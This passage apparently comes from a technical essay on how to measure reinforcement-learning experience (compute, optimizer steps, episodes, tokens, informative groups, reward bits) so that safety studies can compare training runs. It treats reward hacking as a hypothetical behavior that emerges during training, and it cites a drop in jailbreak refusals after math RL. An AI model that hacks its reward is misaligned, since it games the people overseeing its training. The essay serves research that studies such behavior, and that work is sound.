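The same reasoning applies to a language model that acts as judge. An 8B policy at 8 operations per parameter uses 64 billion operations per token, and a 100B judge that reads each answer once uses 200 billion. The judge then accounts for about three quarters of the run's compute. If a short program could give identical scores, replacing the judge with it would cut the total by about three quarters without changing the policy's training.

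Budget planners are right to count the judge and idle chips, since someone has to pay for them. For a study of behavior, it makes more sense to leave both out, or at least to report them separately. Compute is useful for planning because it covers every design choice, but for the same reason it rises with things that are not part of the policy's experience.

### Model size and amount of training

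Even with an exact FLOP count, doubling a model's parameters halves the number of episodes it can run on the same compute, if its answers stay the same length.

Tan and colleagues give the clearest picture of how this works out. They used GRPO to train 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on over 50,000 math problems. Their measure was test loss, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong. For a model of size N, they fitted

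log(test loss) = −k(N) × log(C) + E(N)

where E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) measures how efficiently the model learns. In an earlier version of the paper, which stopped at 14 billion parameters, k was 0.0075 for the smallest base model and 0.068 for the largest. Ten times the compute therefore cut the smallest model's test loss by about 2% and the largest one's by about 14%.

They found that k rises with size and then levels off:

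k(N) = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

K_max is the limit, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. The team used models of up to 32 billion parameters to predict the learning efficiency of the 72B model, and the prediction was close. The same formulas fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. This is some of the best evidence that results from small models can carry over to larger ones, though it concerns a single skill in two families of models. The reported fits (R² above 0.99) also look tighter than those for individual models in the earlier version (R² between 0.29 and 0.92). Noise probably matters less when a fit also covers the large differences between model sizes.

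The ranking of model sizes depended on whether training was measured in data or compute. Larger models stayed ahead throughout at equal training data, but at equal compute the 32B model was ahead of the 72B model at first, because the same FLOPs gave the 32B model about 2.25 times as many updates.

Some algebra in the earlier version explains the reversal. If compute is proportional to model size times data, switching from data to compute leaves each model's slope k(N) unchanged, so the trend within a model is the same in either unit. But the switch also moves each model's curve sideways by an amount that depends on N, so curves that don't cross on one axis can cross on the other.

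In a safety study, matching models by compute can confuse the effect of size with the effect of training. Suppose a 72B model hacks its reward less often than a 32B model at equal FLOPs. The larger model may have a weaker tendency to hack, or it may simply have had less than half as many updates. Matching the models by episodes would distinguish these explanations, but would give the larger model 2.25 times the compute. To separate the effects of size and training, a study has to vary and report both.

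In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, Llama 4 Scout passed the 8B model's performance with one-sixth as much RL compute. Both models start at zero on an RL axis, even though pretraining left them with very different abilities. Matching them by RL compute would therefore be a poor choice for studying a behavior that depends on how capable a model has become. Matching them by pass rate would be just as poor if the behavior depends on how many times reward has adjusted the weights, because Scout reaches the same pass rate with far less training.

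### Expressing performance as compute

Hilton and colleagues found a way to express performance as an amount of compute. They studied games, where scores often rise unevenly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. A curve of score against compute therefore has bumps that come from the scoring rules.

Their solution was to define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute with which any model in the same family, of whatever size, could reach the same score. Suppose a badly chosen model used 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a score that the best-sized model reaches with 10¹⁹. Its intrinsic performance is 10¹⁹. The measure ignores the wasted compute and the bumps in the scoring. With it, the learning curves became regular enough to fit a power law in model size N and interactions E:

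I^(−β) = (N_c ÷ N)^α_N + (E_c ÷ E)^α_E

I is intrinsic performance, and the other symbols are constants fitted for each game. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as it gets more practice, so whichever is larger limits the agent's performance. As with ScaleRL, the law fit the data only after an initial period, usually the first 1/64 of training.

This scale would be attractive for a safety study because a small run and a large one would count as equal when they had reached abilities that take the same compute to produce efficiently. But measuring it requires a family of models trained in the same way at different sizes, and the measure can't be extended to scores that no model in the family has reached. Hilton and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch, whereas language models get most of their ability from pretraining. Tan and colleagues looked for an equivalent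 in large language models and did not find one.

Compute can also mislead when runs train on different tasks. Hilton and colleagues found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on recognizing handwritten digits before it was using compute efficiently. They suspect that the delay between an action and its reward explains much of the gap. They lengthened that delay in the digit task and found that the number of interactions needed for 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the delay. Frontier runs increasingly include long agentic tasks, and a model may learn much less per FLOP on those tasks than on short math problems.

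Training compute can also be compared with inference compute, which a model uses to answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts for its o1 model to estimate that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more RL training. On log-linear curves, a tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raises the score half as much as a tenfold increase in inference. If Ord is right, large ratios of RL compute correspond to modest differences in ability, and a frontier run with thousands of times the FLOPs of an academic one may be less far ahead than that ratio suggests.

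The figure of 10,000 is very sensitive to the RL slope. In the Berkeley experiment, adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data raised the gain on AIME 2024 from 3.9 to 6.6 points per doubling of compute. If the RL slope in Ord's comparison were steeper by the same factor, about 240 times more RL would be enough. If the RL curve were approaching a ceiling, as in ScaleRL, perhaps no amount would be enough. The two kinds of compute are also hard to separate, because RL often teaches a model to write longer answers, which use more inference. Ord's estimate is best read as a description of one model family on one benchmark, not as an exchange rate between RL and inference compute.

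### Fitting a curve to a safety behavior

Khatri, Cheng, Tan, Hilton and their colleagues all fitted their laws to task performance, measured by pass rates, benchmark scores, test loss or game scores. None of these laws describes reward hacking, deception or sycophancy.

Task reward is the easiest case for such a law, because training is designed to raise it. A behavior that the reward doesn't measure can increase or decrease. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics steadily improved the models on other math tests, did little for coding, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Some of Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on held-out training problems was still rising. In both cases, the curve fitted to training problems would have wrongly predicted the model's performance on some other tests.

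The Berkeley group measured safety only before RL and at step 200. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Qwen's score for refusing correctly fell from 29.4% to 21.0% after training on mathematics. When the training data also included coding problems, the score fell to only 24.7% after the same number of steps and episodes. Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, went from 27.3% to 25.6% on the same math data. The drop therefore varied with both the model and the training mixture, even though none of the three runs was meant to affect refusals. One measurement after training can't determine a curve with three unknowns, but someone could try to fit one by measuring refusals at the group's checkpoints, which run up to step 350.

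Such a test would be most informative where reward has stopped changing. In the longest ScaleRL run, the second 50,000 GPU-hours added only about 5% of the total gain in pass rate. Reward hacking should also have nearly stopped changing in that half if it changes only while reward is rising, but it could have kept changing throughout if it depends on the number of updates, and the pass-rate curve is compatible with both possibilities.

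## When is an optimizer step comparable between runs?

If reward hacking depends on how many times training has adjusted the weights, researchers should count optimizer steps, because the weights change only at those steps. Steps also take no extra work to record, since training software numbers them and labels checkpoints with them. Small safety studies therefore often plot results against steps. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for 4,500 optimization steps each.

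Yet 4,500 steps in one study can involve less data than 800 in another, because researchers choose how much goes into each step. In the Berkeley runs behind their scaling forecasts, Cheng and colleagues sampled 512 prompts per RL step and generated 16 responses to each, or 8,192 episodes. They then made one pass over the episodes in minibatches of 128, with an optimizer step after each minibatch. That makes 64 optimizer steps if the 128 counts responses, but only 4 if it counts prompts. An appendix specifies prompts, so

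optimizer steps per RL step = 512 ÷ 128 = 4

Each optimizer step used 2,048 responses. The 200 RL steps contained 800 optimizer steps, and the extended run's 350 RL steps contained 1,400. In the same appendix's fit of scores against steps, however, "optimizer step" means the full RL step.

The safety study generated 72 responses per batch. If it took one optimizer step per batch, its 4,500 steps used 324,000 responses, while Berkeley's 800 steps used 1.6 million. On that assumption, the safety run was 5.6 times as long as Berkeley's in optimizer steps but a fifth as long in episodes.

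### What goes into a step

At each step, the software uses a batch of episodes to estimate the gradient, the direction that would raise reward fastest. The estimate is noisy, but a larger batch averages out more of the noise and so makes the step's direction more accurate. The learning rate sets the step's length.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give a formula for the aim. On average, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about

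cosine ≈ c ÷ √(1 + ν ÷ B)

where B is the batch size in episodes, c is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach, and ν is the noise scale, which measures how much single episodes disagree about the direction. A cosine of 1 means perfect aim, and 0 means that the step is no better than a random one.

When GRPO trained a small network to control a simulated running robot, the measured noise scale rose from 144 with episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 with episodes of 200. With c = 1, a batch of 512 would give a cosine of 0.88 on the short task but only 0.34 on the long one. If language models behave similarly, a step on long agentic tasks makes less progress than a step on short math problems with the same batch size and learning rate.

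The software can also take several steps on the same batch of episodes, either by splitting the batch, as the Berkeley group did, or by going over it more than once. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), which uses RL to make models forget selected knowledge, took two passes over each batch, so its limit of 150 optimizer steps allowed only 75 batches of new episodes.

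After the first optimizer step on a batch, the policy differs from the one that generated the episodes. GRPO and PPO limit the resulting error by clipping. They divide each token's probability under the current policy by its probability when it was generated. If this ratio has passed a limit in the direction the advantage favors, the token adds nothing to the gradient. A common range is 0.8 to 1.28. When the policy has just generated the batch, every ratio starts at 1, so clipping can affect only the steps after the first.

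Clipping can remove much of a step even when it affects few tokens. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reran saved checkpoints on identical data with and without clipping. With large batches, clipping affected only about 0.5% of tokens, but the gradient from those tokens was more than half as large as the full gradient.

Episodes can also be out of date before the first step begins. In the continuous setup that Khatri and colleagues preferred, the trainers could get up to 8 updates ahead of the generators. Some steps then train on answers from an older policy, which may have made mistakes that the current policy no longer makes.

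### The critical batch size

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when a larger batch can replace additional steps. Let G be the true gradient of the loss, Σ the covariance of the gradients from single examples, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. A step of size ε, using a gradient estimated from B examples, lowers the loss on average by about

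ε|G|² − ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) ÷ B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from curvature, and noise in the gradient makes it larger. With the best choice of ε, the improvement is

ΔL = ΔL_max ÷ (1 + B_noise ÷ B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG

ΔL_max is the improvement from a step without noise. Suppose a run would need S_min such steps to reach some level of performance. With batch size B, it needs

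S = S_min × (1 + B_noise ÷ B) steps

and, multiplying by B,

E = E_min × (1 + B ÷ B_noise) examples, where E_min = S_min × B_noise

Subtracting 1 from S ÷ S_min leaves B_noise ÷ B, and subtracting 1 from E ÷ E_min leaves B ÷ B_noise. Their product is 1:

(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum number of examples (E_min) divided by the minimum number of steps (S_min). A run at that batch size takes 2 × S_min steps and 2 × E_min examples.

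Suppose a behavior takes at least 100 steps and at least 100,000 episodes to appear. The critical batch size is then 1,000 episodes.

| Episodes per step | Steps needed | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 200 | 600 | 120,000 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 1.1 million |
| 20,000 | 105 | 2.1 million |

Below the critical batch size, going from 100 to 200 episodes per step nearly halves the steps and adds only 9% to the episodes, so episodes are the comparable unit in this range. Above it, going from 10,000 to 20,000 saves 5 steps and nearly doubles the episodes, so steps are the comparable unit. Neither unit works for comparing a batch of 100 with one of 10,000, because the second run takes a tenth of the steps and ten times the episodes.

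McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers, a small language model and video games, using the best learning rate for each batch size, and it fitted most of the runs. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for one simple network to at least 10 million observations for Dota 2, and it typically grew tenfold or more during training. A fixed batch size can therefore start above the critical size and end below it.

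Whether steps are comparable also depends on the optimizer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* that Adam, the most common type of optimizer in language-model training, has a much larger critical batch size than plain gradient descent. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* cautions that estimating the critical batch size from gradient noise is a shortcut that depends on strong assumptions.

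### Batch size in RL on language models

In 2026, two teams tested whether language models trained with RL follow this pattern. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math with GRPO. They took one optimizer step per batch, generated 8 responses per prompt, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a common rule for Adam. They recorded how much training the model needed to score about 77% on competition problems.

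| Prompts per step | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁶) | Steps to target | Responses used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 120 | 122,880 |
| 256 | 1.41 | 60 | 122,880 |
| 1,024 | 2.83 | 15 | 122,880 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 12 | 196,608 |
| 256 | 1 (not raised) | 100 | 204,800 |

Increasing the batch from 128 to 1,024 prompts cut the number of steps needed to an eighth and left the number of responses unchanged, as the theory predicts below the critical batch size. At 2,048 prompts, the model needed 60% more responses. The step counts are approximate because the team evaluated the model only at intervals, but the change at 2,048 prompts also appears in the full learning curves.

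The last row is relevant to anyone who enlarges a batch without changing the other settings. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without raising the learning rate cut the number of steps by only a sixth and increased the number of responses by two thirds.

Li, Quan and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they took eight optimizer steps per batch, which is closer to common practice. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. To reach 15% accuracy, batches of 4,096 responses needed 1.4 times as many responses as batches of 512 at the lowest learning rate they tried, and 2.3 times as many when the learning rates for both batch sizes were ten times higher. With that increase, the critical batch size implied by their runs fell from about 9,000 responses to about 2,000. They explain that a large batch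 covers the same distance in fewer, longer steps, which lose more progress to curvature.

The critical size therefore depends on the learning rate as well as on the task and model, so a safety researcher can't assume that a value from another paper applies. Both teams also measured it for math accuracy. A behavior that appears in few episodes, such as a rare form of reward hacking, could have a noisier gradient and a different critical size.

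### Weighting steps by the learning rate

Under Adam, the learning rate says a good deal about how far a step can move the weights. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient doubled, the division would cancel the doubling. A weight moves by about the learning rate when its gradients agree from step to step, and by less when they conflict. So

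steps × learning rate

is a rough limit on how far any weight could have moved. If the rate changes during the run, the limit is the sum of the rates over all steps. For Berkeley's 800 optimizer steps at 10⁻⁶, it is 0.0008. Unlike a plain step count, the limit is zero for a run with the learning rate at zero.

The actual distance can be far below the limit. If all 800 steps pointed in unrelated directions, they would move a weight only about as far as 28 steps in one direction, since distance then grows with the square root of the number of steps. Batch size affects where a run falls between these extremes. In the formula from Wei and colleagues, the cosine grows with the square root of the batch size as long as the batch is far below the noise scale, so movement in the useful direction is roughly proportional to

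steps × learning rate × √(episodes per optimizer step)

This expression accounts for the results Li, Wang and colleagues obtained when they doubled the batch size. If the learning rate is also raised by a factor of √2, the expression predicts half as many steps, and they measured 0.50 to 0.67 of the original number. If the learning rate is unchanged, it predicts 0.71 of the original number, and they measured 0.75 to 0.83.

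*Two Clocks* provides a harder test by comparing when training collapses at different batch sizes. Without clipping, runs with 512 responses per batch collapsed after 648 optimizer steps, and runs with 4,096 collapsed after 56 to 80. Steps × learning rate is 0.0065 for the small batch and 0.0016 to 0.0023 for the large one, a three- to fourfold difference. Multiplying by the square root of the episodes per step gives 0.052 for the small batch and 0.036 to 0.051 for the large one, which nearly closes the gap. The runs also collapsed after similar numbers of responses, about 30,000 to 50,000.

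The agreement is only approximate. Across 21 runs without clipping, the learning rate had a weaker effect than the expression implies. Clipping also delayed the collapse, by a factor of about two for small batches and four for a large batch at double its usual learning rate. Comparing a run that relies heavily on clipping with one that hardly uses it could be off by a similar factor.

The expression is even less reliable between different models, because moving every weight by 0.001 may transform one model and barely affect another. Distance in the weights also doesn't translate simply into changes in output. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so tripling the learning rate should raise it about ninefold, but it rose 16-fold in Tabacof and Joglekar's negotiation runs.

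### Adapters and full training

Many small safety studies don't train all of a model's weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product the software adds to it:

new weights = W + U × V

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and U and V have rank 32, then U is 4,096 by 32 and V is 32 by 4,096. Together they hold 262,144 trainable numbers, 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) used LoRA for RL because full training did not fit in 48 GB of memory. Frontier developers don't have this memory limit, so a safety study may have to compare steps that update only LoRA adapters with steps that update all the weights.

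Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* supports such comparisons. It reports that LoRA learns as much per example as full training and reaches the same final performance when a few details are right. The lab's *LoRA Primer* adds that in RL this holds even at small ranks. *SRPO* (2026) used rank-128 LoRA and got 97.8% of full training's score on a math competition, but its method also gives the model feedback on every token, which may suit LoRA better than a single reward per episode.

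It also matters which matrices get adapters. According to Thinking Machines Lab, adapters on the attention layers alone do worse, even with the same number of trainable parameters. The safety study with 4,500 steps put adapters on only two of the attention matrices, so its models may have learned less than they would have from the same number of steps of full training.

Learning rates also differ between LoRA and full training. A LoRA optimizer step changes U and V, and its effect on the full weights depends on the current sizes of both. The *LoRA Primer* says LoRA typically needs a learning rate 20 to 100 times higher than full training. A reader's summary of the lab's earlier post, also called *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), gives a factor of about 10.

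The uncertainty in this conversion factor is large enough to reverse a comparison. The safety study's learning rate rose to 10⁻⁵ and then fell along a cosine curve. If it ended at zero, the rates over all steps add up to about 0.0225, or 28 times Berkeley's 0.0008. Dividing by 10 to convert from LoRA to full training reduces that ratio to 2.8, while dividing by 100 reduces it to 0.28. Learning-rate-weighted steps are therefore of little use for comparing an adapter run with a full run unless someone has measured the conversion factor for that model.

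Two runs with matching training curves can still produce different models. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and divided the same number of adapter parameters among the layers in different ways. The versions learned equally well during training but differed by 4.5 points in accuracy at evaluation. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that the two methods leave different structures in the weights and that LoRA preserves more of the model's earlier knowledge. Models usually learn refusals before the RL run begins, so an adapter study could find that RL leaves refusals intact when full fine-tuning would have eroded them.

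### When to count steps

Optimizer steps are most comparable between checkpoints from a single run with fixed settings. The batch size, clipping and number of passes are then the same at every checkpoint, so later checkpoints have had more of the same training. Højmark and colleagues' comparison of early and late o3 checkpoints meets this condition if OpenAI did not change the training recipe between them.

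A falling learning rate can still distort the trend within one run. If the rate ended at zero in the safety study with 4,500 steps, the last 450 steps account for only about 0.2% of the summed learning rate. A behavior that seemed to level off over those steps might have done so only because the learning rate was so low. Plotting the behavior against the summed learning rate would show this.

Steps are also suitable for comparing separate runs of one recipe, such as two runs that differ only in the reward. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO at equal steps and equal batch sizes, so both algorithms had the same number of episodes. Which one did better still depended on the batch size. In math, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 episodes, while GRPO tied or led with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. A safety result from one batch size may also fail to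 hold at others.

When runs use different batch sizes, plotting them by optimizer step can make a behavior seem to arise sooner than it does. Suppose that in the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, each model had begun to hack its reward on reaching 77%. The hacking would have appeared at step 120 with 128 prompts per step and at step 15 with 1,024. Both models would have trained on 122,880 responses by then, but a reader of the step plot might conclude that large batches encourage hacking.

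The same effect can mislead a developer who applies a small study's result to a large run. Suppose hacking appears at step 2,000 in a study with 72 episodes per step, and the developer's run uses 8,192 episodes per step with a suitably higher learning rate. Suppose also that hacking follows the trade-off between steps and data. If the critical batch size is far above both batch sizes, hacking should appear in the large run around step 18. If the critical batch size is 1,000 episodes, it should appear around step 150. In either case, a developer who first checked for hacking at step 2,000 would be far too late.

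## Should training experience be counted in episodes or tokens?

Episode and token counts avoid the main problem with optimizer steps because they don't depend on how a researcher divides the data into batches. However, only the token count reflects task length. A one-line sum and a day-long software job each count as one episode, but the software job may take thousands of times as many tokens.

The case for counting episodes is that reward usually arrives once per episode. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a typical setup for coding agents. Tests on the agent's final code give a reward of 1 or 0, and a confirmed hack counts as a failure. All passing attempts in a group then get the same advantage, whatever the quality of the code. In such a setup, a behavior can earn reward only once per episode, so the episode count is the number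 of times training can reinforce it.

The argument for counting tokens is that they reflect how much the policy had to do and most of the compute it used. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming, with 32 attempts at each of 16 problems per step, or 512 episodes. Answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, and one step took around four hours on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 1,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's updates also used 512 episodes each, so an episode count would treat them as equal to these, but they averaged under 10 GPU-hours on faster chips.

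Some training recipes also give long answers more influence. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so an answer of 20,000 tokens contributes ten times as many terms as one of 2,000. Other versions of GRPO average within each answer first, which gives every answer the same weight.

### Informative groups

Many episodes contribute nothing to training, because under GRPO the policy learns nothing from a group whose episodes all earn the same reward. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, all G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. That leaves

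share of informative groups = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With groups of eight, the share of informative groups is 99.2% when the policy's success rate is 50%, 57% at 10%, and 7.7% at 1%. The formula is symmetric, so the share at 99% is the same as at 1%. A run of 100,000 episodes would contain about 12,400 informative groups at a success rate of 50% and fewer than 1,000 at 1%. Raw episode counts therefore overstate training on very hard and very easy tasks.

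Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 math problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 56% of groups of eight would be informative, and a check that drew groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 57%. Even groups of 64 would leave 17% of the problems without a signal, partly because the model had solved 7.2% of the problems every time and had never solved another 4%.

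The share of informative groups can also fall quickly during a run. Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,000 math problems, with eight attempts at each. The share of groups with only correct answers rose from almost none to over half within 50 steps, then settled near 75%. About 5% of groups were still all wrong at step 250, leaving roughly 20% informative.

Long agentic tasks often have the opposite problem, with nearly every attempt failing. *SpeechGym* (2026) trains a voice agent to handle customer requests by talking to a simulated caller and using software tools. Only 16% of its four-episode groups were informative when the sole reward was for completing the task.

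| Tasks | Group size | Informative groups |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems, fixed model (Bay and Yearick) | 8 | 56% |
| The same problems and model | 64 | 83% |
| Math problems, late in training (Xu and colleagues) | 8 | About 20% |
| Customer service by voice (*SpeechGym*) | 4 | 16% |

Some training software uses dynamic sampling, which replaces uninformative groups by generating more until the batch holds only informative ones. Each step then trains on a constant number of groups, but generates more and more episodes as the share of informative groups falls. When that share is 20%, filling a batch takes five times as many episodes as the step trains on. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, generates attempts at a problem until it can assemble a group with a suitable mix of successes and failures. In either system, "episodes" could mean those generated or those trained on.

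Other researchers select problems beforehand. In *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the 2,000 of 6,000 problems that had pass rates between 20% and 80%. With groups of eight, at least 83% of groups on these problems would be informative at the start of training. An episode from that run carries more signal than one from an unfiltered run.

GRPO learns from differences in reward among answers to the same prompt, so a safety-training run of many thousands of episodes can be useless if those answers all earn the same reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) first applied GRPO to 30 prompts for 300 steps, with eight prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. The model showed no learning after these 19,200 episodes, likely because a model instructed to be safe often refuses a harmful request all eight times and earns full reward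 each time. GRPO worked after the training set grew to 1,000 prompts. The paper does not report how many groups of answers had identical rewards, so this explanation remains untested.

Counting informative groups instead of episodes would correct for much of this, but only if the group size stays the same. At a success rate of 1%, 64,000 episodes contain about 620 informative groups when divided into groups of eight, but about 470 when divided into groups of 64, even though the share of groups that are informative rises from 7.7% to 47%. The expected number of successes is 640 either way.

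Informative groups also differ in strength. Bay and Yearick proved that when k of a group's G answers are right, GRPO's update is the average direction that favors the right answers over the wrong ones, multiplied by

√(k × (G − k)) ÷ G

In a group of eight, this factor is 0.33 with one right answer and 0.50 with four, so treating the two cases as equal is a small error. The difference is larger in a group of 64, where the factor is 0.12 with one right answer and 0.50 with 32.

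A good supply of informative groups doesn't guarantee learning. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 hard math problems on which models improved slowly. On average, these problems contributed to 2.1 steps per run, compared with 3.1 for problems that the models learned and 5.3 for easy ones. But models improved slowly even on the 35 hard problems that contributed at least as often as the average learned problem.

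The formula applies only to methods that compare episodes within a group. PPO uses a value model's prediction as its baseline, so eight failures can still produce nonzero advantages. GRPO can also apply a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and this penalty acts on every group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 problems that the model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts, and this penalty dominated the updates. The model learns nothing about the task from groups with uniform results, but the penalty can pull its policy back toward its earlier behavior.

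### When answers get longer

A token axis has a different weakness, because the number of tokens per episode can change during the run. Suppose answers lengthen evenly from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens while the number of episodes per step stays fixed. Answers average 6,500 tokens in the first half of the steps and 15,500 in the second, so the first half uses 6,500 ÷ 22,000, or about 30%, of the tokens. A behavior that appears halfway through the steps therefore appears about 30% of the way along the token axis.

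For any even change from length a to length b, the first half of the steps uses

share of tokens = (3a + b) ÷ (4 × (a + b))

If answers lengthen evenly during training, the share of tokens generated by the halfway step falls toward 25% as the final length b grows, but never below it. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers grew from around 300 to over 1,200 tokens in 80 iterations. If the growth was even, about 35% of the tokens had been generated by iteration 40.

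Sudden changes in length have a larger effect. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the word "wait", which often marks a model rechecking its work, was nearly absent early in the R1-Zero run and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400, or 77% of the way through the steps. Suppose answers had lengthened steadily from almost nothing until the length limit doubled at step 8,200, then stayed at twice that length. Step 8,000 would then be only 46% of the way through the tokens, and rechecking would appear to emerge mid-run rather than late.

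Researchers often deliberately change the limit on answer length. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), raising it from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens increased the average answer from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, after which the length leveled off. Each step then used about 60% more tokens than before.

Answers can also get shorter during training. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage with a limit of 8,000 tokens. This stage cut the model's average answer, measured under a looser limit, from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Later stages with higher limits lengthened the answers again. If a run's answers shortened by that proportion at a steady rate, the run would use 60% of its tokens by the halfway step.

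Longer answers often don't mean proportionally more learning, which counts against measuring experience in tokens. *Logic-RL* (2025) compares two runs, one whose answers kept getting longer with no gain in accuracy and another whose accuracy rose considerably while its answers got slightly shorter. In *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026), accuracy on easy questions stopped improving but the answers kept getting longer. *SimpleRL-Zoo* warns that unstable training can make a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. If experience were measured in tokens, all of that repetition would count as extra experience.

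Zhang and colleagues found that, across the checkpoints of a run, accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the average answer length. However, first training the model to judge whether solutions were correct raised the whole line. At about 70,000 tokens per answer, accuracy was around 38% with this preparation and 33% without it. They also plotted accuracy against average answer length, not the total tokens used in training, so the result doesn't establish total tokens as a measure of progress.

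### Information per episode

A reward of pass or fail contains very little information compared with the text that earned it. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord expresses the difference in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The average information in a pass-or-fail reward is

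bits per episode = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a pass-or-fail reward peaks at 1 bit when the success rate is 50%, and drops to 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. It falls by a factor of 12 between 50% and 1%, and the share of informative groups of eight falls by almost exactly the same factor.

The limit applies to the whole episode, so information per token falls as tasks get longer. For reasoning models of the o1 generation, Ord assumes at least 10,000 tokens per episode, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For long agentic tasks, he considers a million tokens a reasonable guess, drawing on tests in which the evaluator METR let o3 use about 16 million input and output tokens per task. RL on such tasks would yield less than one bit per million tokens. He estimates that a model gets about 3 bits from every token late in pretraining.

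Process rewards, which score parts of an episode, raise the limit. They can distinguish between failed attempts, which pass-or-fail rewards cannot do even when some attempts show much better debugging than others, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. *SpeechGym* added 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracted 0.1 for each failed one, which raised the share of informative groups from 16% to 99.6%. The trained agent's success rate on a separately built test rose from 24% to 53%. The paper does not give a comparable test score for training without the process reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that reward.

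The extra information is still small relative to the amount of text. On that test, the trained agent averaged 24 turns and about 48,000 tokens per task. One scored tool call per turn would provide at most 24 bits, or one bit per 2,000 tokens, which is thousands of times less than Ord's figure for late pretraining. A process reward also changes what training encourages. *SpeechGym*'s bonus favors successful tool calls whether or not the task needs them. And because rewards arrive many times per episode, the number of episodes no longer equals the number of times a behavior can earn reward.

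A second reply is that bits don't measure useful change. Ord acknowledges that one bit is only an upper limit, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded can be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A further difficulty for safety studies is that the limit applies to what the policy can learn about the grader, not to how far its behavior can move. A higher learning rate produces a larger change from the same number of episodes, as in Tabacof and Joglekar's two negotiation runs. A few bits may also be enough to make a model prefer one strategy it already has over another.

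Small LoRA adapters work well in RL, as the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also reports. This fits the idea that RL teaches a model relatively little. According to *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab attribute the adapters' success to the few bits that each episode provides. The same paper finds that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per parameter. If we count only the reward for correct answers, R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes supplied at most 5.3 million bits. At 3.95 bits per parameter, five rank-32 adapters of the size described earlier, each attached to a single matrix, could store that much. If adapters stored only half as much per parameter, it would take ten, still far fewer than the hundreds of such matrices in a large language model.

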